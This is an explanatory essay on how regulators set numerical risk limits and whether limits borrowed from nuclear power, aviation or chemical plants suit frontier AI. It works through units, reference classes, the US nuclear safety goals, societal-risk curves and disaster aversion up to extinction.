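# Choosing which hazards to compare AI with when setting acceptable risk

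## Why limits on AI risk are borrowed from other hazards

Regulators of dangerous activities often state how much risk they will accept. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants failures that would stop an airliner from flying on and landing safely to occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regards the risk from a nuclear plant as unacceptable if the plant exposes a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites both figures as examples of the kind of limit that does not yet exist for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People who want a number for AI therefore tend to take one from another hazard, and the number depends on which hazard they pick.

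In safety regulation, *risk* combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an explosion that kills ten people is a risk, while the mere possibility that a tank might explode is a hazard. A *risk tolerance* is the greatest risk that a society or regulator will accept from an activity. Some tolerances are stated only in words, such as a rule to go ahead if the risk is low. A *risk limit* is a tolerance stated as a number, such as the ONR's 1 in 10,000.

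AI developers mostly use a different tool, the *capability threshold*, a level of model ability that triggers safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A model that reaches this threshold needs stronger protection against misuse and theft. The threshold determines when the company should act, but not how much risk may remain afterwards.

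Capability thresholds and risk limits can work together. Koessler and colleagues propose that a company first decide what risk is acceptable. It would then model how an AI system could lead to harm, and use the model to work out the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. Day-to-day decisions would rest mainly on the capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to test than risks are to estimate. Methods for estimating AI risk remain unsettled, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) show in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. But if the company doesn't first decide what risk is acceptable, nobody can tell whether the capability thresholds are set at the right level.

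### What AI developers state about tolerance

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set out the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. They could define those thresholds by capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that companies usually chose capability thresholds, whereas safety-critical industries judge severity and likelihood together.

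Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. For each capability threshold, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety, for instance that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing the model. Neither these recommendations nor the policy's rules for risk reports set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. The policy's numbers measure other things, such as a doubling of the rate of AI progress in the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic does publish reports that "quantify risk" across its deployed models (Anthropic, 2026), and these must also explain whether the models' benefits justify the risks. The company makes that judgment afresh each time, without a fixed limit on the estimated risk.

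OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI does not deploy a model if the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds "acceptable risk levels". The framework therefore sets thresholds for severity, but its rule for accepting risk gives no probability above which such an incident becomes unacceptable. A complete limit would include both, such as "no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an incident with over 50 deaths".

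OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, works in a similar way. It bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", and it requires safeguards even during development for a model with "Critical" capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reached the Critical level for the first time on 1 September 2026. Given suitable tools and access, the model, Astra, can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. The rating triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell from it what chance of a serious attack OpenAI would accept once those safeguards were in place. The framework's wording may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging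 Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way.

The evidence on the other large developers is older. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published policies of twelve companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none documented a process for setting that tolerance. xAI quantified the harm (more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism) but gave no probability. These findings do not establish what Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI state in late 2026, but they suggest that the gap in the Anthropic and OpenAI policies is typical of the industry.

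Some developers judge *marginal risk* instead, which is the difference a model makes compared with some baseline, often the models that competitors already offer. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such baselines move. Each release might add little to the existing risk while the total keeps rising. A limit taken from reactors or aircraft at least stays fixed. Anthropic's policy allows reasoning about marginal risk, but requires the board's approval when that reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

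OpenAI also aspires to use *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, with evidence, about the risk from a system. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is difficult. A safety case still requires a tolerance, because reviewers have to know how low a risk it must demonstrate.

Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies have to prove that they meet it. AI developers mostly govern themselves. They have no official figure to work from and no accepted method for producing one, so an existing limit for another hazard is an obvious place to start.

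### Individual risk, societal risk and ALARP

*Individual risk* is the yearly probability that a given person dies from a hazard. The ONR's 1 in 10,000 is a limit on individual risk to a member of the public. *Societal risk* is the yearly probability of a single event that kills many people, stated separately for different death tolls. A regulator might, for example, allow a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident with at least 100 deaths, but only a 1 in a million chance of one with at least 10,000.

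Two hazards can pose the same individual risk but very different societal risks. Suppose a hazard gives each of a million people a 1 in a million chance of death per year. It could kill about one person every year, or it could kill all of them together about once in a million years. Only a measure of societal risk distinguishes these cases.

UK regulators impose a duty as well as numerical limits. *ALARP*, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", obliges an operator to reduce risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The duty matters most when the annual risk to a member of the public is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the level below which the ONR calls the risk "broadly acceptable". Suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death per year, and a new safety system would halve this for 40 years. The system would prevent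 0.2 deaths on average, so if preventing one death is worth £2 million, the system is worth £400,000. The operator would have to buy it at £600,000, because that is not grossly more than it is worth, but could reasonably refuse at £40 million.

Behrens and Özcan report that this case-by-case duty, ALARP, plays a larger role in UK nuclear practice than the numerical limits do. Someone who applies the 1 in 10,000 limit to AI without ALARP adopts only part of the British rule, and arguably the less demanding part.

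### Limits in different units

Koessler and colleagues give the British figures per plant-year, but the figures concern the death of a particular member of the public, so the full unit is per person, per plant, per year. A person who lives near two plants could therefore face almost twice the limit without either plant breaching it.

The FAA's figure has a different unit and a different *endpoint*, the event whose probability the limit restricts. Its unit is an hour of flight and its endpoint is a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing. Neither a year nor a person comes into it. To get a yearly figure for one aircraft, multiply the limit by the hours that the aircraft flies. An airliner in regular service might fly 3,000 hours a year, in which case:

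10⁻⁹ per flight-hour × 3,000 flight-hours per aircraft-year = 3 × 10⁻⁶ per aircraft-year

That is one such failure in about 330,000 years of service. An aircraft that flew half as much would have half the yearly figure. With further assumptions, the same limit can be converted into a yearly figure for a passenger or for all the world's airliners.

| Unit | Assumption | The FAA limit in this unit |
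|---|---|---|
| One flight-hour | None | 1 in 1 billion |
| One passenger, one year | 50 hours in the air; the failure kills everyone aboard | 1 in 20 million |
| One aircraft, one year | 3,000 hours of flight | About 1 in 330,000 |
| World fleet, one year | 25,000 aircraft at 3,000 hours each | About 1 in 13 |

The aviation limit looks twenty times stricter than the ONR's 1 in a million in the passenger row and three times looser in the aircraft row. Only the passenger row gives one person's yearly chance of death, which is what the ONR measures. Even this comparison is rough, because certification engineers apply the FAA figure to each type of failure separately. If an aircraft had a hundred types of catastrophic failure, each exactly at the limit, the passenger's risk would be a hundred times higher, at 1 in 200,000 per year.

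Identical numbers can also mislead when they measure different harms. According to Behrens and Özcan, US reactor operators must keep the frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and the frequency of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million per reactor-year. The two British figures use the same numbers for the risk of death, but core damage may kill nobody. To compare the core damage limit with the British figures, an analyst has to multiply it by the chance that core damage would kill a particular neighbour of the plant. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, the neighbour's risk would be 1 in 10 million per year, a thousand times lower than the upper British figure.

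AI has no obvious counterpart to the flight-hour or the reactor-year. A limit could apply to each model, each company, each decision to release a model, or the whole industry. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a release decision in which a company might accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor succeeds in acquiring a biological weapon with the system's instructions. If a regulator instead allowed each model a 1 in a million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, 100 models in service with independent risks would together pose a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per year. That is 100 times the risk allowed if the same limit applied to the whole industry, so a proposed limit of "one in a million" is ambiguous unless it specifies what it applies to.

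### The usual comparisons

People who want to borrow a risk limit for AI from one other hazard usually turn to nuclear power, aviation, pathogen research, chemicals or public health. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's proposal for an FAA-style testing regime, while *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would treat AI the way the country treats nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. The choice of hazard might depend on how many people a single event could kill, whether the damage is irreversible, whether people choose their exposure, whether those who bear the risk also benefit, and how reliable the risk estimates are. It may also depend on whether AI is more like electricity, a general-purpose technology that most of the economy uses, or more like a hazardous installation,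 which needs a licence because an accident there could harm many people.

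## The argument from one hazard's limit to another's

Some people estimate how likely AI is to cause a disaster by looking at how often comparable hazards have caused one. Others decide how much risk from AI to accept by looking at how much people accept from comparable hazards. Both groups choose a *reference class*, the set of hazards they compare AI with, but a class that suits a forecast can be useless for setting a limit.

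### Forecasting a harm and limiting it

Forecasts face an old difficulty that philosophers call the *reference-class problem*. Everything belongs to many classes, and the frequency of an outcome differs from one class to the next. In *The Logic of Chance*, the Victorian logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. His chance of benefiting from a move to Madeira is 10% if we count him as an English person and 90% if we count him as a tuberculosis patient, and the statistics do not settle which class to use.

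Hans Reichenbach, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That would help a doctor who had records of English tuberculosis patients in Madeira. It helps much less with AI systems more capable than any yet built, because there are no statistics on them. Alan Hájek, in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), argued that the problem also affects theories that treat probability as something other than frequency, such as degree of belief. He proposed treating conditional probabilities as basic. Smith then has one probability of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and he need not have an unconditional one.

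In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for the chance that superhuman AI will cause human extinction by 2070, and got estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes were interpreted and combined. Among known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and biological warfare, the weighted average chance of extinction over fifty years was about 0.005%. Among species that met a newly capable competitor, as large mammals did when humans arrived, it was 6.7%, more than a thousand times higher. Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep choosing the class it likes. Freitas-Groff replied that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that it is useful to know which class a high or low estimate depends on.

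If one class of hazards predicts disasters better than another, forecasters have a reason to prefer it. But no accident record could show that a limit of 1 in a million was right, because the number of deaths that occurred doesn't establish how many deaths people ought to have tolerated.

A regulator setting a limit wants to group hazards that impose risk on similar terms, whereas a forecaster wants to group hazards that fail in similar ways. A dam and a chlorine plant fail for different reasons, but if they threaten equally many neighbours, who had the same say in the matter and receive the same benefits, there is a good case for holding both to the same limit. Two identical reactors might deserve different limits if one is a city's only source of power and the other powers cryptocurrency mining.

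It is easy to confuse a limit on risk with a measure of how often harm occurs. Freitas-Groff's data on product defects include the share of cars that manufacturers recall, the share of drugs that they withdraw, and the US standard for acceptable cancer risk. The recall and withdrawal rates are frequencies, but the cancer standard is a decision about how much harm to permit. It is a good estimate of how often products cause cancer only if their actual risk is about the permitted level.

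### The argument in four premises

Someone who borrows a limit of *r* for AI from another hazard *H* relies on four premises:

1. Society accepts risk *r* from *H*.
2. Society was justified in accepting it.
3. AI resembles *H* in every feature that bears on whether a risk is acceptable.
4. *r* measures the same thing for *H* and for AI.

If like cases should be treated alike, it follows that *r* is acceptable for AI. If any premise is false, *r* might still be a sensible limit for AI, but the precedent is no reason to think so.

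Even the claim that society accepts *r* is a simplification. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1994) that people accept courses of action, with their benefits and risks, rather than risks in isolation. A driver may overtake a slow car to save time, but put off a trip home until well after the bars have closed to avoid drunk drivers, because waiting is little trouble. On this view, "society accepts the risk from reactors" is short for "society accepts reactors, given the electricity they supply and the alternatives to them". After a court case about vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) surveyed the standards that agencies and independent institutions used, and similarly found no fixed level of risk that was acceptable in all cases.

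A borrower could point out that regulators do write limits that don't mention benefits. For example, a rule might set a limit of 1 in a million on the risk to someone who lives at a plant's boundary for 70 years. Fischhoff thought this was a fault in such rules, which treat a worker who chose cheap housing near the gate exactly like a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived. A better reply is to concede the point and count benefits and alternatives among the features that AI has to share with *H*. That saves the claim that society accepts *r*, but it makes the resemblance harder to establish.

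Even if two limits share units and endpoints, *r* may not measure the same thing in both, because they may leave out different causes of harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission excluded sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material from its reactor safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring those risks, according to its 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Much of the concern about AI is about deliberate misuse, so the same figure would have to cover far more if applied to AI.

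The appropriate limit also depends on how the risk is estimated. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed limits for reactors that were meant to be compared with mean estimates of risk. It noted that higher limits would be appropriate if analysts used conservative estimates, which deliberately overstate the risk.

Someone who borrows a numerical limit from another hazard could take care to copy its exclusions and estimation method too. But copying the reactor limit this way would set a limit on AI accidents and none on misuse.

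### Bootstrapping from past acceptance

*Bootstrapping* derives the limit for a new hazard from risks that society has accepted before. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues examined it for the NRC in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980). One version, based on *revealed preferences*, assumes that society has found a satisfactory balance between the risks and benefits of existing technologies by trial and error, so an analyst can infer the acceptable risk from current practice. Another version uses *natural standards*, such as the background radiation that humans have lived with throughout their evolution. It assumes that a level of exposure people have always had is tolerable.

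Behaviour reveals a preference only if people knew the risk, could have refused it and had something else to choose. Builders handled asbestos for decades without knowing that it could kill them. Residents may have fought a chemical plant and lost. A town that burned coal in 1900 had few other fuels. In each case, an analyst who looked only at the risk people lived with would record it as accepted. A limit based on that risk would then allow the next technology to impose as much risk as people bore through ignorance, weak bargaining power or a lack of alternatives.

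Natural standards avoid some of these problems because nobody's bargaining power determined the background level of radiation. But people put up with background radiation because they can't escape it, which is a poor reason to add more. Natural standards also don't account for benefits, and they can't be applied to hazards with no natural counterpart, such as AI.

Defenders of borrowing can reasonably answer part of this critique by pointing out that a limit an agency set openly, after consultation, is better evidence of what is justified than a risk people drifted into. Comparison also helps identify waste. A country that spends $50 million to prevent one death from reactors but refuses to spend $1 million to prevent one on the roads could save more lives with the same money. The Atomic Industrial Forum used this reasoning when it suggested a spending criterion equivalent to $1 million per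 life saved, which it considered comparable to the median for other health and safety measures.

Consistency only requires that similar hazards have similar limits. It does not show that the older limit is right. If AI and nuclear reactors deserve the same treatment and regulators have been too lax about reactors, they should tighten the reactor limit.

Official precedents also change. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final rules within 18 months (NRC, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*). Zhang (2026) reported in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that the agency planned to keep its scientific model of radiation risk but drop the requirement to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which closely resembles the British ALARP duty. Anyone who now cites American nuclear regulation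 as a precedent for AI has to specify which version they mean and why that version was the justified one.

### The US nuclear safety goals

The NRC's safety goals are an unusually clear example of a regulator choosing a reference class in public. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, a presidential commission recommended that the agency better explain its approach to safety. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed trial goals in 1980. The agency then held two workshops, invited comments on a draft in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years and adopted a final policy in August 1986.

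The policy has two goals in words. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual. Their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. Two numerical objectives help the agency to judge whether plants meet these goals:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
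- For the population near the plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Around 1980, about 1 in 2,000 Americans died in an accident each year, and about 1 in 500 died of cancer. The objectives therefore come to roughly 1 in 2 million per year for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 per year for cancer.

The NRC used Americans' rate of fatal accidents to judge whether a plant's added risk would be significant. Unlike ordinary bootstrapping, this did not require supposing that Americans approve of that rate. According to the NRC history, the Commission thought 0.1% low enough that people who live or work near a plant would have no special concern about it, though it added that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant. The value judgment lies mostly in deciding what counts as significant and in choosing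 0.1%. The critique of revealed preferences therefore applies less strongly here than to a limit equal to the risk of some existing technology.

The choice of class still has a very large effect. The table keeps the fraction at 0.1% and changes only the class, using rounded US death rates from around 1980. The figure for natural hazards follows from a proposal by the engineer Chauncey Starr, whose earlier work on voluntary and involuntary risks is the best-known use of revealed preferences.

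| Reference class | Yearly risk of death | Limit at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| All causes of death | 1 in 110 | 1 in 110,000 |
| Cancer | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Accidents | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Natural hazards | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |

The loosest of these limits is about 9,000 times the strictest. A limit set as a percentage of the risk from a class of hazards also rises and falls with that risk. If drug overdoses, which mostly count as accidents, pushed the accident rate up by 40%, the permitted risk from reactors would rise by 40% too, although nothing about reactors had changed.

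The proposals that the NRC received or knew of varied just as much. Starr suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 per year, equal to the normally accepted risks of routine living. He suggested a design target of 1 in 100 million, about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. The Atomic Industrial Forum wanted no significant increase in a neighbour's yearly risk of death and took that to mean 1 in 100,000.

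The Advisory Committee compared reactors with coal, estimating that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. For the same output from a nuclear plant, it proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. A 1,000-megawatt plant running all year generates 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so the upper limit would allow it almost nine such deaths a year. The Atomic Industrial Forum, the nuclear industry's trade body, proposed 0.1 deaths a year for a plant of that size, about 90 times fewer. Its figure was stricter because it compared the harm with the background rate of ill health rather than with the harm from coal.

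A proposal to hold AI to "the nuclear standard" would also have to account for the number of people exposed. Suppose 1,000 people live within a mile of a reactor that just meets the objective for prompt death. On average, the reactor would kill one of them every 2,000 years. If AI imposed the same individual risk on 8 billion people, it would kill about 4,000 a year. Both nuclear objectives limit individual risk, not societal risk, as the Advisory Committee recognised for the cancer objective in 1985. The prompt-death objective keeps the number of deaths small only because few people live near a reactor.

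The risks allowed under the 0.1% rule also add up across hazards, just as the risks allowed under a limit for each AI model would add up across models. If a thousand new technologies each added the full 0.1%, together they would double the risk of accidental death.

Finally, the objectives have less legal force than the phrase "society accepts" might suggest. The NRC says the 1986 policy statement is not a regulation, though it influenced the agency's later guidelines. During the two-year trial, the agency did not use the goals in licensing. Reactors had to comply with detailed rules on design and operation whether or not an analyst calculated that they met the 0.1% objectives. The objectives are therefore only one part of how the NRC regulates reactors, just as the British limit applies alongside ALARP.

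### Which similarities count

Anyone who applies one hazard's limit to another needs to know which differences between them matter. A simple test is whether a difference would justify a different limit if all else were equal. For example, two chemicals might have the same benefits and be equally likely to cause the same illness in the same people, but the illness passes within a month with one and is permanent with the other. A stricter limit for the second chemical seems justified, so reversibility matters. If the chemicals differed only in that a state laboratory invented one and a private company invented the other, it would be hard to justify different limits.

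Fischhoff reports that the EPA's survey led it to list considerations that may affect acceptability. Natural candidates for the test include the certainty and severity of the risk, its reversibility, whether people chose it, whether they receive compensation, and the advantages of the activity and its alternatives. Familiarity is also on the list, but it is a harder case. People may tolerate more risk from cars than from an unfamiliar machine, but passing the test requires a justification for a different limit, and a habit of tolerance is a weak one. Unfamiliar hazards are often harder to estimate and may cause more anxiety. Once an analyst has accounted for the uncertainty and counted the anxiety as a harm, familiarity may give no further reason for a different limit.

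The test can mislead when features matter only in combination. A person's consent to a risk matters little unless the person understood the risk, so an analyst who tried the test only on uninformed people would wrongly conclude that consent is irrelevant. The test also doesn't work for features that can't be varied separately, such as the irreversibility of human extinction.

A hazard does not always have to resemble AI completely for its limit to be useful, though. If AI differs from reactors only in ways that call for a stricter limit, the reactor limit is a ceiling for AI, even if nobody can say how far below it the right figure lies. But if some differences call for a stricter limit and others for a looser one, a list of them cannot show which way to adjust the reactor limit unless someone also estimates their sizes. Suppose the number of people at risk calls for a limit ten times stricter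 than the one for reactors, and the benefits of AI call for one five times looser. If the two factors simply multiply, the limit for AI should be twice as strict. If the sizes of the two adjustments were swapped, it should be twice as loose.

Other uses of analogy are less demanding. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, including weapons, arms control and power plants. Critics of these comparisons often object that AI is general-purpose software that private companies develop quickly and that inspectors would struggle to monitor. Hatz found that the comparison often helps despite these differences. Nuclear strategy provides concepts, such as deterrence, that writers can use to describe how AI rivalry differs from the Cold War. Early plans for international control of atomic energy make bold proposals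 for AI easier to discuss. The Soviet Union rejected one such plan, the American Baruch Plan of 1946, because it saw an attempt to lock in American dominance. An AI treaty that froze one country's lead might fail for the same reason.

The lesson of the Baruch Plan carries over to AI because rivals in both cases may distrust an agreement that preserves the leader's advantage. The many differences between uranium and software hardly affect this. A numerical risk limit is harder to carry over, because any relevant difference between the hazards could change the appropriate number by a factor of ten or a thousand. A writer who discovers that nuclear inspections would not work for AI has learned something about how to monitor AI, as Hatz notes, while a regulator who adopts an unsuitable limit may simply permit too many deaths or forbid a worthwhile technology.

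Several of the differences that the critics list have little bearing on the limit itself. The difficulty of monitoring AI, for instance, is a reason to doubt that a regulator could enforce a limit, but it would not by itself make a given chance of death more or less acceptable. Regulators could also borrow a procedure from nuclear practice and still choose a threshold for AI on other grounds. They could require AI developers, like nuclear operators, to demonstrate that certain risks stay below thresholds fixed in advance, as some of the work on domestic safety that Hatz reviewed recommends.

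## Scale: how limits change as the possible death toll grows

When two hazards cause the same number of deaths on average, some regulators set a stricter limit for the one that could kill many people at once. Their reasons matter for AI because its worst outcomes could kill everyone. When the possible death toll reaches billions, small disagreements about how fast a limit should tighten lead to very different limits.

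### Societal-risk curves

Safety engineers compare accidents of different sizes with a *societal-risk curve*, also called an FN curve. It shows, on logarithmic axes, the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a fire that kills 10 people and a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a gas leak that kills 200. The curve is at 1.1 in 10,000 for 10 deaths, because either accident would kill at least that many, and at 1 in 100,000 for 200 deaths.

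A regulator can draw a limit on the same chart and require the plant's curve to stay below it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an engineering textbook, gives the general formula:

F(N) ≤ C / N^α

C sets the height of the line and α sets its steepness. If α is 1, the line has a slope of −1, and an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. Frequency multiplied by deaths is then the same all along the line, so engineers call the line risk-neutral. If α is 2, the slope is −2, and the larger accident has to be a hundred times rarer. This extra strictness towards large accidents is called *disaster aversion*.

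Regulators disagree about the slope. A 2009 comparison by the Danish Environmental Protection Agency shows a slope of −2 in the Dutch limit for hazardous installations and in an earlier Danish recommendation. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) assumed a slope of −1 in HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, which told inspectors how to judge sites with major accident hazards. Sandia National Laboratories also recommended −1 for trains carrying natural gas, in the US Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020). The limits differ in height too:

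| Limit | Slope | Highest yearly frequency of accidents with 100 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| UK, in HSE's withdrawn guidance | −1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| US, recommended for natural gas by rail | −1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Netherlands, hazardous installations | −2 | 1 in 10 million |
| Denmark, recommended | −2 | 1 in 100 million |

Some countries used no curve. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, Germany set distances between plants and homes by modelling standard accidents, without estimating how often they would happen. Iceland used fixed distances, such as 1,100 metres between a very large explosives store and housing. France sorted accidents into five classes of frequency and five of severity, and refused to approve a plant if a possible accident fell in the worst severity class, even at the lowest frequency. These countries regulated similar plants in different ways,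 so chemical plants offer no single precedent for an AI limit.

### From 50 deaths to 8 billion

The British limit goes back to Canvey Island in the Thames, where people lived around a group of industrial installations. After the operators made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) used this case to set a general criterion that the risk from a single industrial site is intolerable if the estimated frequency of accidents killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 per year. In July 2024 HSE still presented the document as the approach its inspectors use.

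The criterion fixes one point on the chart. To extend it to the death of all 8 billion people, an analyst has to choose a slope:

- Slope −1: (1/5,000) × (50 / 8 billion) = 1.25 × 10⁻¹² per year, or 1.25 in a trillion
- Slope −2: (1/5,000) × (50 / 8 billion)² ≈ 8 × 10⁻²¹ per year, or 8 in 10²¹

| Deaths | Yearly limit at slope −1 | Yearly limit at slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
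| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | About 1 in 130 billion billion |

At 1,000 deaths, the steeper line is 20 times stricter. At 8 billion, it is 160 million times stricter.

The same document's limit on individual risk gives a third answer. Like the ONR, HSE treats a 1 in a million chance of death per year as broadly acceptable. If a hazard kills either everyone or no one, each person's risk equals the frequency of the event, so by this limit a 1 in a million yearly chance of extinction would be broadly acceptable. This allows 8,000 expected deaths a year and is 800,000 times looser than the line with a slope of −1. Advocates of strict and loose limits on AI could therefore both cite HSE accurately.

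### Why the extended line is not a usable limit

HSE warned that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and might not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Extinction differs from the industrial risks at Canvey Island much more than either of these does. Other limits for industrial sites also stop at modest death tolls. In Hong Kong, the limit line drops vertically at 1,000 deaths. Hung and Lee (2020) explain in *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong* that a plant may not pose a risk of killing more than 1,000 people unless the frequency is below 1 in a billion per year, which they regard as "effectively non-credible".

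The limits also apply to each site separately. At a slope of −1, the British criterion allows a site 0.01 expected deaths a year from accidents of any given size. That may be reasonable for a chemical works, but applying the same limit to AI as a whole would give a technology used around the world the allowance of a single site. HSE puts the individual risk from electricity at around 1 in a million per year, or about 60 deaths a year in a country of 60 million people, and notes that electricity prevents many more deaths than it causes.

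The height of the Dutch line likewise depends on the number of sites. TU Delft shows that the line is consistent with a national limit shared among 1,000 installations. With 10 installations, the same formula would allow each a frequency 100 times higher. For AI, the result would again depend on what the limit applied to.

Even if everyone agreed on the line, no developer could show that it complied. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk of extinction is below 1.25 in a trillion per year would take about 2.4 trillion years without an extinction. Calculation doesn't help much either. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency reports that different teams' estimates for rare chemical accidents can easily differ by a factor of 100. The standard Dutch method leaves out accidents rarer than 1 in 100 million per year, which is 8,000 times the frequency a developer would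 have to demonstrate. Assessments of particle colliders have considered whether they could destroy the Earth, but they relied on evidence from physics and astronomy that has no obvious equivalent for AI.

The effect of such a limit would depend on who had the burden of proof. If developers had to show that they met the limit, it would amount to a ban. If a regulator had to show that they had breached it, the regulator would need good evidence that the risk was above 1.25 in a trillion, and might struggle to convince a sceptical court of even that.

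### The dispute over disaster aversion

*The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* (Linnerooth-Buyer, 1993) compared two groups of 1,000 people, each with one expected death a year. In the first group, each person faces a separate 1 in 1,000 risk. In the second, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies together.

Opponents of disaster aversion see no reason to spend more on protecting people who would die together than on protecting people who would die separately. Suppose the same budget could prevent either ten expected deaths on the roads or five in explosions. A regulator who chose to prevent the explosions because they kill people together would allow five more expected deaths. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, whom Linnerooth-Buyer quotes, argued that officials have a moral obligation to save as many lives as they can, which implies a slope of −1.

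Disaster aversion can also conflict with fairness, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney pointed out in 1980. Suppose a regulator can either expose two people to a 1 in 2 chance of death each, or expose 1,000 people to an independent 1 in 1,000 chance each. The expected number of deaths is one either way. Spreading the risk is fairer, but it creates a tiny chance that hundreds will die, whereas concentrating it can kill at most two. A regulator who cares only about the probability of each death toll, and especially dislikes large tolls, should therefore put the whole risk on two people.

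Linnerooth-Buyer replied that people may care about more than the death toll. They may object to a single event deciding everyone's fate when nobody has any control over it. This answers Keeney, but it makes the aversion about lack of control rather than the number of deaths, and lack of control is just as objectionable in a hazard that kills three people. Tightening a limit on AI once for its scale and again for involuntary exposure would be a mistake if both adjustments rested on the same objection.

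A better defence is that large accidents do damage beyond the deaths. A town that loses 1,000 people in a night may also lose its hospital staff, its main employer and much of its social life, while 1,000 deaths scattered across a country would have no such effect. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency gives this extra burden on the community as a reason for a slope steeper than −1. But the burden doesn't imply that an accident with ten times the deaths should be exactly a hundred times rarer. A regulator could estimate the damage directly and add it to the deaths. HSE's guidance, since withdrawn, moved away from a fixed formula. It cited research that questioned explicit aversion to scale, and it told inspectors to rely on expected deaths.

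A slope of −2 is therefore at best a rough allowance for indirect harm. The case for a strict limit on extinction doesn't depend on that slope, because even a risk-neutral line requires an event that kills everyone to be 160 million times rarer than an accident that kills 50.

### Whether extinction is more than a larger number

The argument from indirect harm fails at extinction, because no survivors would be left to suffer that harm. If human extinction deserves a stricter limit than 8 billion deaths alone would justify, it must be for another reason.

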